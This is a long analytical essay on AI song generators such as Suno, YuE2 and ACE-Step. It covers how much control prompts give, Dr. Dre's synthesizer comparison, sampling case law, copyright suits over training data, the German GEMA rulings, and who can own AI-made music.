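ACE-Step 1.5, an open model from February 2026, does more of the planning for the user. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that takes a vague request, works out the tempo, key, length and structure, and can also write the lyrics. A diffusion model then renders the audio. The developers call the language model a "Composer Agent", which is a fair name when the user has typed only one sentence.

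The YuE2 paper divides song-making into three levels. Text and lyrics state an intention. A score sets the melody, harmony, rhythm and form. Performance and production set the exact timing, tone and mix. Someone using a synthesizer or a drum machine has to work at the second and third levels, even if only on one part, while someone using a text prompt can stop after the first.

### How much a prompt settles

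On the drum grid, the user made all 128 choices. In MusicGen's format, a three-minute track has 180 × 50 × 4 = 36,000 tokens. (MusicGen works in 30-second stretches, so a longer piece has to continue from what came before.) A prompt such as "a slow West Coast rap beat with a high synthesizer lead and a heavy kick drum" doesn't fix any of these tokens. It makes some more likely and others less likely throughout the track, and random draws determine the rest.

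Another way to compare them is in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice. The drum pattern is 128 bits. A MusicGen token is a choice among 2,048 entries, or 11 bits, so the three-minute track takes 396,000 bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so the prompt has about 60 bits. The drum programmer and the person typing the prompt supply fairly similar amounts of information. The programmer gets 2.67 seconds of drums, exactly as entered. The person typing the prompt gets three minutes of finished music, so almost everything specific about that music has to come from somewhere other than the prompt.

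These figures depend heavily on the format, however, and newer models use far fewer codes:

| Model | Codes per second | Codes in three minutes | Bits in those codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen (2023) | 200 | 36,000 | 396,000 |
| YuE2 (2026) | 25 | 4,500 | 67,500 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 (2026) | 5 | 900 | about 14,400 |

The number of codes has fallen by a factor of forty since 2023, but a one-sentence prompt doesn't determine forty times as much of the song, because the developers moved the detail to a later stage. After generating the codes, both YuE2 and ACE-Step 1.5 produce 64 numbers for each twenty-fifth of a second of audio, or 288,000 for a three-minute track, and the user doesn't choose any of those either.

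Tokens are a rough measure of musical decisions for other reasons too. A one-second note takes up 200 MusicGen tokens, while a chord change and a singer's entry can fall within the same fiftieth of a second. Many tokens record details such as room echo, which few listeners would call a decision. Tokens also depend on one another, because once a note has begun, much of what follows is predictable. The 396,000 bits are the most the format can hold, and a real song involves much less free choice.

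The comparison is also a little unfair to the song generator, because everyone who makes music with a machine leaves many decisions to the people who built it. MusicGen's codec would encode the bar of drums above as about 533 tokens, and the person who programmed the beat didn't choose any of those individually. Roland's engineers decided most of what a snare hit sounds like.

Counting melodies and chords would be better, and an experiment in *YuE2* comes close to doing that, although its purpose was to check whether the model's audio follows its scores. The researchers took 192 realistic user requests, each with lyrics. For each request, the model wrote two scores and made a recording from each. The researchers then compared each score with both recordings.

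On a scale from 0 to 1, a musical score and its own recording agreed at 0.95 for melody and 0.92 for chords, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for the same score and the other recording. Two songs made from the same description and lyrics therefore had little melody or harmony in common. Unrelated songs would also show some agreement, so part of the overlap may be coincidence.

The request had more influence on the tempo, which was within 8 percent of the other score's in about two-thirds of cases. The rhythm of the singing overlapped at 0.61, perhaps because the same words lead to similar rhythms. A person who supplies a description and full lyrics has therefore decided the words, the style and, roughly, the tempo, but not the tune, which for most listeners is a large part of a song's identity.

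Prompting can still take skill. Someone who knows which words produce which sounds will get closer to the intended result than a beginner. Dre may have meant this if he did tell T.I. that AI needs "programming". But a prompt writer describes the kind of music they want rather than specifying the hits, as a drum programmer does.

### Starting from the producer's own music

Dre told the Times that he wanted to see what AI would do with something he had just made. If he records eight bars with a melody and chords and uploads them, the system has a tune to work from, and it can use the recording in several ways.

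A token model can encode the recording and continue it. One version of MusicGen reduces a recording to a profile of how strongly each of the twelve notes of the scale sounds over time, then generates new audio to match that profile. To get a cleaner profile, its developers first split the recording into drums, bass, vocals and everything else, as *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) describes. Other systems can replace a single passage, using the music on either side as a guide.

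ACE-Step 1.5 offers most of these options in one model. It can keep a melody and change the sound around it, redo a single passage, add an instrument to an existing track, or build a full arrangement around a short idea. According to Gong and colleagues, it can generate a whole song in less than ten seconds on a good home graphics card, so a producer can try dozens of versions in an afternoon. Users can also adapt the model to their own style with a few of their songs.

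*YuE2* reports a test of how much of the producer's tune survives. The researchers took 948 existing songs, used software to transcribe a recording of each into a score, and had the model perform the scores in new styles. For each new version, a song-recognition system searched more than 10,000 recordings for other performances of the same song. Its first match was correct for 71 percent of the new versions, compared with 0.3 percent when the model received the same lyrics and style but no score. With a second recognition system, the figures were 38 percent with the score and 0.2 percent without.

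So a producer who supplies the melody and chords can keep the part of the song that makes it recognisable, at least with this model. But the versions without a score got higher automatic ratings for musicality, 5.69 against 5.10, and for how well they matched the requested style, perhaps because an old song's chords don't always suit a new genre. A producer who insists on his own chords could therefore get a worse-sounding result than one who lets the system replace them.

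**Choosing between versions.** After the upload, the producer listens to the results. In Suno's editing program, Suno Studio, each request produces two clips, and the user adds one to the track or dismisses it. A choice between two clips conveys one bit of information, and a choice among sixteen conveys only four. This measure surely understates what a good producer contributes, because he compares everything he hears with what he wants and can reject all of it, as he might with a guitarist's first ideas.

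Choosing among several versions of a song does seem to improve the music. In tests of YuE2, picking the best of eight versions instead of the better of two raised the average quality score from 6.73 to 6.96. Part of that gain is built in, because software picked the versions using one component of the same score. A separate rating of production quality hardly changed. Since software made the selections, choosing well among versions isn't always a sign of a person's taste.

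The more serious limit is that a producer can only choose from the versions the system generates. If he wants the bass to drop out in the sixth bar, he may have to wait a long time for a version where that happens by chance.

**Editing.** It's much quicker to ask for the change directly, and song generators have moved closest to conventional music software in how they handle editing. Suno's Studio 2.0 came out on 13 August 2026, ten days before the Times published its interview. Suno accepts uploads of audio files and of MIDI, a format that stores the pitch, timing and loudness of notes instead of sound. Users can draw notes with a mouse, play them on a keyboard and correct them later. They can also turn a recording into notes, or give a set of notes a new instrument or style. MMR Magazine's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with AI chatbot and MIDI support* reports that the pitch and rhythm stay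 the same when users change the instrument or style.

Other features work on recordings. An earlier update, announced in Suno's *A Whole New Level of Creative Control*, let people upload up to eight minutes of audio, split a track into twelve stems and remake a song section by section. It also added a slider for how closely the result should follow the upload. In September 2026, Suno released v6, a new model that users can ask for a different singer in the chorus or a change to one word of the lyrics. It is supposed to leave the rest of the song alone. In *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), Suno's chief executive gives the example of taking a riff from 45 seconds into a track, isolating the guitar and building a beat around it. The model also accepts images and video, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

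Suno hasn't published figures on how reliably any of this works. The nearest evidence again comes from YuE2, whose users can edit the score and have the model perform the new version. After small edits, the model played 84 percent of the changed notes at the right pitch, and got about 80 percent of the changed chords and 73 percent of the changed rhythms right. It kept 90 to 94 percent of the unedited melody and harmony as written. This gives users useful control, but a drum machine plays a changed step every time and leaves the other 127 cells as they were.

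Suno warns that new clips in Studio 2.0 can land slightly ahead of or behind the beat, and recommends checking them against a metronome.

*YuE2* gives an example of a longer session, in which a researcher and a language model turned a Mandarin pop song into an English jazz song over nine steps and fourteen recordings. The researcher said what should change, the language model rewrote the score and lyrics, and YuE2 generated a recording of each new version. The researcher then chose the final one by ear. Nobody played an instrument, and the researcher's role was closer to directing than to playing, as is much of a record producer's work.

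In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Phipps (2026), who manages the product at Suno, writes that people put themselves into music through "hundreds of tiny instinctive choices". He recommends text prompts for inspiration but calls them "no substitute" for playing or recording a part. He had a reason to say so, since he was advertising Studio's new keyboard features, but it is still a notable concession from a company that became famous for making songs from text. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation*, a review of an earlier version, reached a similar view, finding Studio great for a "tune-up" but not a good choice of composer.

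When a producer adds a generated string part to his own tune, it may be most like hiring an arranger, because the part contains notes he didn't think of, which a synthesizer doesn't normally supply. But producers have always taken ideas from other people and stayed in charge of the record, so the comparison doesn't weaken Dre's case much.

### Presets, arpeggiators and loops

A defender of Dre could object that this overstates how much control the older machines gave their users. In the 1960s, people mostly used drum machines to accompany home organs, and those machines had preset rhythms such as bossa nova and no way to program others. The organist pressed a button and set none of the 128 cells. Preset patterns persisted, and Roland's TR-505 of 1986 had 48 of them.

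Synthesizers have similar shortcuts. A preset recalls a complete set of sound settings that somebody else worked out. An arpeggiator plays the notes of a chord one after another, in time, for as long as the player holds down the keys. Producers can also buy loops, short recordings of drums, bass or other sounds that repeat smoothly. Plenty of well-liked records contain all of these. It isn't obvious why a generated beat shouldn't count as a tool if a preset beat does.

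Suno now sells both kinds of help in one program. Studio 2.0 includes an ordinary synthesizer, with factory presets and an arpeggiator, next to the generator. MusicRadar's *Suno takes another step into music production with AI step sequencer MILO-1080* reviews another Suno product, a 16-track pattern programmer that runs in a web browser. The user can fill in the grid by hand, as on a drum machine, or choose a genre and a key and have the software fill several patterns with beats and melodies. The reviewer wondered where the fun was in the second option. The grid is the same either way, so nobody could tell whether MILO-1080 is a tool just by examining it.

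The objection is right that no clear line separates the devices. Somebody who pressed the bossa nova button in 1965 decided less about the rhythm than a producer who uploads eight bars of his own to a song generator today. But most of the older shortcuts leave the user more to do than a one-sentence prompt does. The bossa nova button supplies no melody, chords or words, so the organist still has to play the tune. An arpeggiator plays only the notes of the chord the player is holding, in an order the player has set. A song generator can supply the tune, chords, words and vocals at once, and the user can publish the result without listening to it.

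Loops are the hardest case for this reply. Some people assemble whole tracks from bought loops without writing a note. They still have to decide which loops to combine and in what order, which is more than a one-sentence prompt requires, though perhaps not much more. It seems better to credit most of such a track's content to the people who made the loops than to the person who assembled them. The same reasoning applies to a generated song, except that no particular person wrote its melody.

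Drum machines and song generators can also both be unpredictable. MILO-1080, like many other pattern programmers, lets the user set the chance that a particular drum plays on a particular step, so that a snare might sound in half the bars. A song generator gets its odds from training, and the user can only influence them. Some musicians want unpredictability, and producers normally keep some accidents they like when making records. Gong and colleagues list "happy accidents" among the things a good music system should produce, and Suno offers a version of v6 that is deliberately less predictable.

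A program can use AI and still resemble a synthesizer. ACE Studio, from one of the companies behind ACE-Step, has an AI singer. According to Sound On Sound, the user writes the notes, attaches the lyrics and picks a voice, and the program sings the part. The software supplies the tone and much of the expression, but the user decides the tune and the words. ACE Studio is AI in the full sense, yet it is closer to a synthesizer than a drum machine is when it plays its bossa nova setting.

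Whether a device is a tool, in the sense Dre's comparison needs, depends on how someone uses it. The user has to decide most of what makes the piece recognisable and be able to get a specific change when he wants one. This is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about how much counts as "most". With the same Suno subscription, a user can meet that standard by reworking an uploaded idea, but not by releasing the first result of a typed sentence.

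## Using other people's recordings: sampling and AI training

A classic synthesizer contains nobody else's recordings. The LM-1 contained drum recordings, but Linn had them made for the machine. A song generator learns from millions of songs that musicians recorded for people to listen to, and the developers mostly didn't ask the musicians first. Dr. Dre's comparison therefore doesn't address objections to how AI companies get their training data.

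The sampler would have been a better example than the synthesizer. It copies a piece of a recording and lets a producer loop it, cut it up or play it at another pitch. Hip-hop producers in the 1980s often sampled recordings before asking permission, if they asked at all. The owners objected, and lawsuits gradually led to a market in licences. Dre knows the sampler well, since he has long favoured Linn's MPC3000, which is both a drum machine and a sampler. Few people now say that a record built on samples isn't real music.

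### The Funkadelic guitar in "100 Miles and Runnin'"

The best-known American ruling on sampling concerns a record that Dre co-produced. N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" (1990) contains about two seconds of guitar from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam". The producers lowered the pitch, looped the passage to fill sixteen beats and used it in five places. The song later appeared in the film *I Got the Hook Up*, and companies that owned Funkadelic's music sued over it. At the time, they were pursuing nearly 500 claims against about 800 defendants.

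In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, the trial judge rejected the claim over the recording. He thought even a listener familiar with Funkadelic wouldn't recognise the source without help, and courts normally ignore copying that trivial. In 2005 the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee reversed him, writing, "Get a license or do not sample."

The appeals court relied on a clause in the Copyright Act that lets anyone imitate a recording, provided the new one consists "entirely" of newly recorded sounds. It inferred that copying even one sound from the original needs permission. The judges also thought that a clear rule would be easy to apply, that nobody samples by accident, and that owners couldn't charge too much for a license because a producer could always replay the part in a studio.

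The appeals court for California and other western states disagreed in 2016 in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone*, a case about a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue". The judges held, two to one, that the clause protects imitators and doesn't make trivial copying illegal. The Supreme Court has never settled the disagreement, so a sample that nobody recognises may infringe copyright in Nashville but be lawful in Los Angeles.

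*Bridgeport* shows that Dre worked on music made partly from other people's recordings, but it is little evidence of what he thinks now. He wasn't a defendant in the appeal, and the decision didn't depend on who chose the sample or why. The case also doesn't settle whether AI training infringes copyright, because the court left the trial judge free to consider fair use, which is AI companies' main defence.

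### Replaying parts on *The Chronic*

In December 1991 a New York judge stopped sales of a Biz Markie record over an unlicensed sample, in an opinion that began "Thou shalt not steal". Dre's *The Chronic* came out a year later. He had musicians such as the bassist Colin Wolfe play parts for much of the album, either copied from 1970s funk records or written in their style. He still used some samples, including Led Zeppelin's drums on "Lyrical Gangbang".

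Replaying has a legal advantage because a recorded song normally involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. A producer who samples the song needs permission for both, while one who replays a passage needs it only for the composition.

Dre told Time in 2001 that an old record might inspire him, but that he preferred to have musicians re-create or develop the sound because "I can control it better". Replaying probably also saved him money on licences. He was still sued, and in 2003 a jury awarded the publisher Minder Music $1.5 million over the bass line of his song "Let's Get High", which resembled one by the Fatback Band.

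His preference for replaying could reflect respect for the owners of recordings or, equally, a wish to avoid paying them. His remark about control is more useful. Someone who avoids samples because he can't change the individual parts has a reason to like software that separates stems or edits a single instrument, and less reason to like a generator that produces a finished take. We can't tell from either preference whether he thinks AI companies should pay for training data.

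The clause that protects replaying also helps Suno. A song generator usually produces new audio instead of reusing pieces of old recordings, so a record company probably can't sue over a generated track just because it sounds like one of its records. Suno argued in a 2025 motion that its songs contain nothing like a sample. But the clause doesn't excuse the copies Suno made for training, and songwriters can still sue if a generated song copies their melody.

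### Dre against Napster

In April 2000 Dre sued Napster, a service that let users copy each other's music files for free, after it refused to remove his songs. His lawyers then gave the company more than 200,000 user names and asked it to block those users. Dre and Napster settled in July 2001. Interscope, which Iovine ran, was one of the record companies that sued Napster separately. Both men have therefore sided with copyright owners against a new technology.

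Dre's embrace of AI is compatible with his earlier objection to Napster, because a Napster user got the actual record and might not buy it, while a Suno user normally gets a different song.

Even so, the suit makes his silence about training data more noticeable. Napster and Suno both used recordings they hadn't paid for, Napster to attract users and Suno to build its early models. More recently, in January 2023, Dre's lawyers told the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene to stop using "Still D.R.E." in a video. These episodes show that Dre has cared about permission when others used his own music. Nobody seems to have asked him whether AI training should require permission too.

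### Where the sampler comparison fails

The owners of the Funkadelic recording could play the N.W.A song in court and point to the guitar. Once the parties know which two seconds the producer used, they can agree on a fee, a share of the royalties and a credit. Nobody can normally trace a generated song to particular recordings this way, because training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly for each batch of recordings, and the model uses those numbers for everything it produces. Researchers are developing ways to estimate how much particular recordings influenced an output, but an estimate spread over millions of songs is a poor basis for a credit.

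It also makes a poor basis for individual payments. If a company divided $100 million a year equally among 20 million recordings, each would earn $5 a year. A famous funk record would earn as much as an amateur's demo, although producers have paid far more than that to sample a single break. So AI companies tend to license whole catalogues from record companies, which then decide what their musicians get.

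A defender of AI could argue that if nobody can find a trace of Funkadelic in a generated song, then perhaps Funkadelic has lost nothing. Dre himself learned from George Clinton's music by listening to it, and nobody thinks he owed Clinton a fee for that. This is a serious argument, and it explains why many people think training should be legal.

But a missing trace may show only that the method mixes its sources thoroughly. A producer who blended a thousand samples until nobody could separate them would still have used a thousand records. Dre also learned at human speed and then competed as one producer, whereas a company can sell what its model has learned to millions of people at once. These differences make the comparison with a young musician much weaker, though they don't prove that training is wrong.

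The sampling market wasn't especially fair to musicians either. Clyde Stubblefield, who played the much-sampled drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", got very little from it. George Clinton spent years disputing Bridgeport Music's ownership of songs he had written. Permission to sample often came from a company rather than from the musicians, and AI licences now have the same problem.

### What Suno copied

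In July 2026 a hacker who had broken into Suno gave some of its source code to the technology news site 404 Media. According to the site's article *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the code appears to date from 2023 and 2024 and lists audio from YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several libraries of stock or free music.

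The datasets named in one file add up to about 382,000 hours, or 44 years of continuous listening, though some recordings may be in more than one. The two largest came from YouTube Music, and one of them held 113,879 hours. Another file counted 2,013,545 clips from the same source. If both figures describe the same collection, the average clip was nearly three and a half minutes long, so Suno was copying whole songs, which is very different from sampling two seconds of guitar.

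The leak added detail to what Suno had largely conceded. The company had already told a court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* suggested that the code could strengthen the record companies' case. Three months later, Suno confirmed the most important part of the leak. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks copyright cases, reports that Suno admitted getting training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a downloading program. Suno denies that this was illegal.

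Suno's copying is not unusual in scale. Çıtak (2026) reports that The Atlantic found four collections of songs used to train AI music models, and the two largest contained 12 million and 9 million songs.

### The American cases and the licences

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued both Suno and Udio in June 2024. Since then some have settled and others have gone on suing:

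| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | In court; second suit September 2026 | Settled October 2025, with a licence |
| Sony | In court; second suit September 2026 | In court; second suit July 2026 |
| Warner | Settled November 2025, with a licence | Settled November 2025, with a licence |

ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026) describes the settlements with Udio that left Sony as the only major label still suing it. Sony filed its second case in New York after the judge refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

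The original suit against Suno in Massachusetts covers 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the judge told the labels to put further works in a parallel case, so they filed one over 60,202 recordings. The maximum award for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $9 billion for the second suit. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, according to The Next Web. A court is unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but the possibility gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

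Suno has asked the court to pause the second suit until it decides whether the copying in the first was fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the case. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a ruling in summer 2026, but no American court appears to have decided yet whether training a song generator is fair use.

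Meanwhile, Suno has been buying licences. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, credits the Warner settlement with making licensed training possible. Suno says it built its v6 model from scratch using only licensed music from partners including Warner, BMG and the French company Believe. Universal and Sony dispute this in their second suit, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. No court has ruled on that allegation.

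A licence from a record company doesn't necessarily satisfy the musicians on the recordings. Tech Times reports that the American Federation of Musicians, which won a fund from record companies in the 1940s, has sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements. The union once fought the Moog synthesizer, but in this case it is arguing with the record companies about who gets paid for the technology rather than trying to stop it.

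The songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery filed another suit against Suno in August 2026, over names and voices instead of copyright. Sixteen more plaintiffs joined in November, including The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Suno's v6 still responds to musicians' names. They say a request for "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and his name in the lyrics. Suno replies that its models convert names into general musical descriptions.

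The headline on Houghton's article overstates the musicians' progress. The judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint, not because the judge rejected Suno's arguments.

Round Hill Music, which owns rights in songs including James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", sued Suno and the AI company Anthropic in California on 17 August 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports that Round Hill doesn't intend to settle either case. Its lawyer, Richard Busch, argued *Bridgeport* for the owners of Funkadelic's music.

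The suit against Suno lists 500 compositions, which at $150,000 each would come to $75 million. Round Hill would have to add thousands more to reach the $1 billion it mentions. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* reports that Round Hill also wants the court to impound or destroy copies held in "model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training. If a court agreed, Suno might have to give up its older models as well as the audio files. That would be far harsher than the normal remedy in a sampling case, where a producer can usually remove the sample and release the record again.

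Round Hill had also sued Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, but dropped that suit in October. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026) notes that the claims against Suno continue unchanged. No court has yet tested those claims.

### Whether training is fair use

American law allows copying without permission if it is "fair". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

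Suno's defence mostly concerns purpose. The company says that any copying took place in a back-end process that the public never saw, and that the result was a new product. Its most helpful precedent is probably Google Books. Google copied millions of complete books to make them searchable, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that this was fair use because search served a different purpose and didn't replace the books. Suno can likewise argue that it copied complete works only to find patterns in them. On this argument, a generated song that doesn't copy a particular record competes with it lawfully, as a new band's song would.

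The record companies can reply that a search engine doesn't produce competing books. Suno copied music to make music, and people may use the results instead of licensing a record or hiring a musician. Even if no generated song resembles any particular recording, millions of new songs could reduce what the originals earn. Lawyers call this market dilution, and whether it counts is one of the main disputes in the Suno case.

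Judges disagree about whether AI training is like teaching a person to write. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, ruling on authors' claims against Anthropic, compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write and held that it was fair use. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt because a child can't produce countless competing works with almost no effort. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. Record companies might do better if they used sales figures and good economists to show that harm.

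The first ruling on AI training from a federal appeals court went against the AI company (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to develop its own search tool. On 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this wasn't fair use, because Ross wanted to be a "direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. Ross reportedly plans to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court*, 2026).

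The ruling gives the record companies limited help. It doesn't bind the court in Massachusetts, and Ross's tool wasn't generative AI, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out. Suno can argue that making new songs is more transformative than finding existing legal opinions. The record companies can reply that Ross's tool didn't write competing summaries, whereas Suno's produces competing songs. The record companies' argument seems stronger to me on market harm, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

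A dispute over song lyrics raises another difficulty for AI companies. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes Anthropic's position that training its model Claude on lyrics, among billions of other works, was fair, and that users cause Claude to reproduce any lyrics that appear in its output. Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' response that a company has little excuse for copying a work it doesn't need.

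The same reply could be used against Suno. If v6 works well on licensed music alone, Suno will struggle to argue that it had to copy unlicensed music. It could answer that in 2023 nobody was selling licences on the scale it needed.

The judge in the lyrics case hasn't made her view clear. On 21 October 2026 she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but let them revise and refile it, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

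Even if a court finds Suno's training fair, the company could still owe money for how it got the audio. Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Universal and Sony say that Suno broke through YouTube's "rolling cipher", a measure that hinders downloading. A separate law prohibits breaking such protections, but Suno disputes that it covers the cipher.

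### The German rulings

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, has won two cases against AI companies in the Munich Regional Court. It beat OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics, and Suno on 31 July 2026 over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Neither ruling is final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. Suno must disclose what it earned from the songs, but the court hasn't settled the damages.

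GEMA complained that Suno could produce versions barely distinguishable from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court banned such close imitations without permission. The court also found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on the songs in the United States, storing them in the model and offering the model to the public.

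The finding about storage matters most for the sampler comparison. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3, which also discards some of the sound but still contains the song. They reasoned that if a model can reproduce "Forever Young", it holds a copy. An English court had reached the opposite view in a case about images.

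The MP3 comparison is reasonable for those six songs but can't be right for all the recordings Suno used. As ordinary MP3s, 382,000 hours of audio would take up about 22 terabytes. A model with five billion internal numbers needs only about 10 gigabytes, roughly two thousand times less. Suno hasn't published the size of its models, but no plausible size would hold all those recordings. A model is most likely to memorise famous songs that occur many times in its training data, so GEMA's choice of songs was sensible. Tracing the source is nearly as easy for these songs as it is with a sample, but it remains impossible for most songs.

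The court also examined American fair use, over 30 pages, because the training took place in the United States. American judges don't have to follow its conclusion.

### Who can own the result

A producer who plays a tune on a synthesizer owns the copyright in that performance, and nobody asks whether the synthesizer wrote it. When music is made with AI, the US Copyright Office does ask whether the machine wrote it, because under its rule copyright protects only what a human created. A federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in 2025, in a case about an image whose owner had named a machine as its sole author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026.

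In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with then-available technology, don't give people enough control to make them authors of the output. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how it is expressed. Trying again and choosing the best result doesn't change that. The Office had already refused to register one man's image unless he disclaimed its AI-generated parts, even though he said he had used at least 624 prompts.

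Nobody owns a copyright in the tune or the recording of a song made only from the request "a slow West Coast rap beat with a high synthesizer lead". Someone who writes the lyrics owns them, but not the melody the system sets them to. Suno can promise its subscribers whatever rights it has, but its contract with them can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

Suppose Dre instead uploads eight bars of his own melody and chords to an AI system and gets back a full arrangement with strings and new drums. He still owns his eight bars. He can claim his tune in the new version wherever listeners can still hear it, but not the string line or drum pattern that the system added. The U.S. Copyright Office took this approach to an image made from an artist's drawing, registering only the parts of the drawing that remained visible.

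Dre could claim more copyright by working on the generated music. If he cuts up the generated parts, chooses among them and arranges them creatively, he can claim that selection and arrangement. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered an image on this basis because its maker had selected and combined many generated pieces. Dre could also have the music replayed, which once spared him from needing the record company's permission. If he has violinists play a generated string line, he can own their recording, given the usual contracts, but probably still not the line itself, because replaying it wouldn't make him its composer.

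The rule affects Iovine's "closet AI producers" because anyone who registers a song must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. A producer who knowingly conceals it could lose the benefit of the registration in court. He may also find it hard to prove years later which notes were his, so he would be wise to keep the original recording and each version he made from it.

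In 2024, the producer Metro Boomin used a sample of "BBL Drizzy", the song Hatcher made with Udio, in a beat. Hatcher wrote the lyrics, so he could license them. But if Udio supplied the melody, voice and backing, as Hatcher's account suggests, those parts probably had no copyright owner in the United States, and Metro Boomin could have sampled an instrumental passage without permission.

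## Who uses AI, who objects, and whether objectors lack talent

Stevie Wonder disproves Dr. Dre's claim that only people who "have trouble creating" see AI as a threat. In 2024, Wonder, Billie Eilish and Nicki Minaj were among 200 musicians who signed an open letter about AI. Herrera (2026), in *Grimes says AI can make music*, quotes the letter's demand that "this assault on human creativity must be stopped". Wonder has won 25 Grammys. He is also unlikely to have opposed synthesizers, since he made several of his best albums in the early 1970s with one the size of a room.

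The letter also said that AI could help musicians if companies used it responsibly. A musician can see AI as a threat and still like it as a tool, which Dre's remark doesn't account for.

Dre may just have been exaggerating, as people do in interviews. If he meant that critics of AI are mostly less talented, a few famous counterexamples don't refute him, because that claim is about musicians in general. But the famous objectors are still worth hearing, because their reasons differ a lot and comparing AI to the drum machine rebuts only some of them.

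### Accomplished musicians who object

DJ Quik, who like Dre is a rapper and producer from Compton, calls generative AI in music "a total violation of culture". *West Coast Rap Legend Trashes Any Artist Using AI in Their Music* (Catlin, 2026) contrasts his remarks with Dre's, though nothing shows that Quik was replying to him. Quik complained that AI mispronounces words and won't have his nuances, and better models could fix at least the mispronunciation. But he also said he would "rather have bad human material than good AI material", so better models wouldn't win him over. His main objection is to recreating an artist who is "still here doing what they do". That objection wouldn't have applied to the LM-1, which didn't imitate any particular artist's voice or style.

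Madonna told *Vogue Italia* in June 2026 that algorithms and AI are "the opposite of taking risks", which to her makes them the opposite of making art. In the longer passage in Paste's *Madonna speaks out against the use of AI* (2026), she also missed working in a room full of painters, musicians and dancers, and disliked record companies' interest in follower counts. Song generators favour whatever is likely given their training data, which partly supports her view, but a producer could also use one to try an idea too odd to spend studio money on. Madonna's own early hits relied on drum machines and synthesizers, so a general dislike of machines doesn't explain her objection.

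The same is true of Thomas Bangalter, who spent decades making electronic music as half of Daft Punk. In *Daft Punk’s Thomas Bangalter Calls Out AI As a Shortcut*, Bland (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "all about the output" and that his creative process is not. This is a good reason for Bangalter to avoid AI, but a weak one for other people.

Ice Cube, Dre's former bandmate in N.W.A, called AI "demonic" in 2023. In *Ice Cube, musician who became famous rapping over samples*, Bove (2023) reports that he compared a cloned voice to a sample and said, "If I don't pay for it, that is stealing." He promised to sue anyone who made or played a clone of his voice. Dre took a similar position against Napster. In the same interview Ice Cube complained that artists were "getting lost in Autotune", so he fits Dre's picture of someone who dislikes new machines, though few people would say he has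 trouble creating. He may have changed his mind since.

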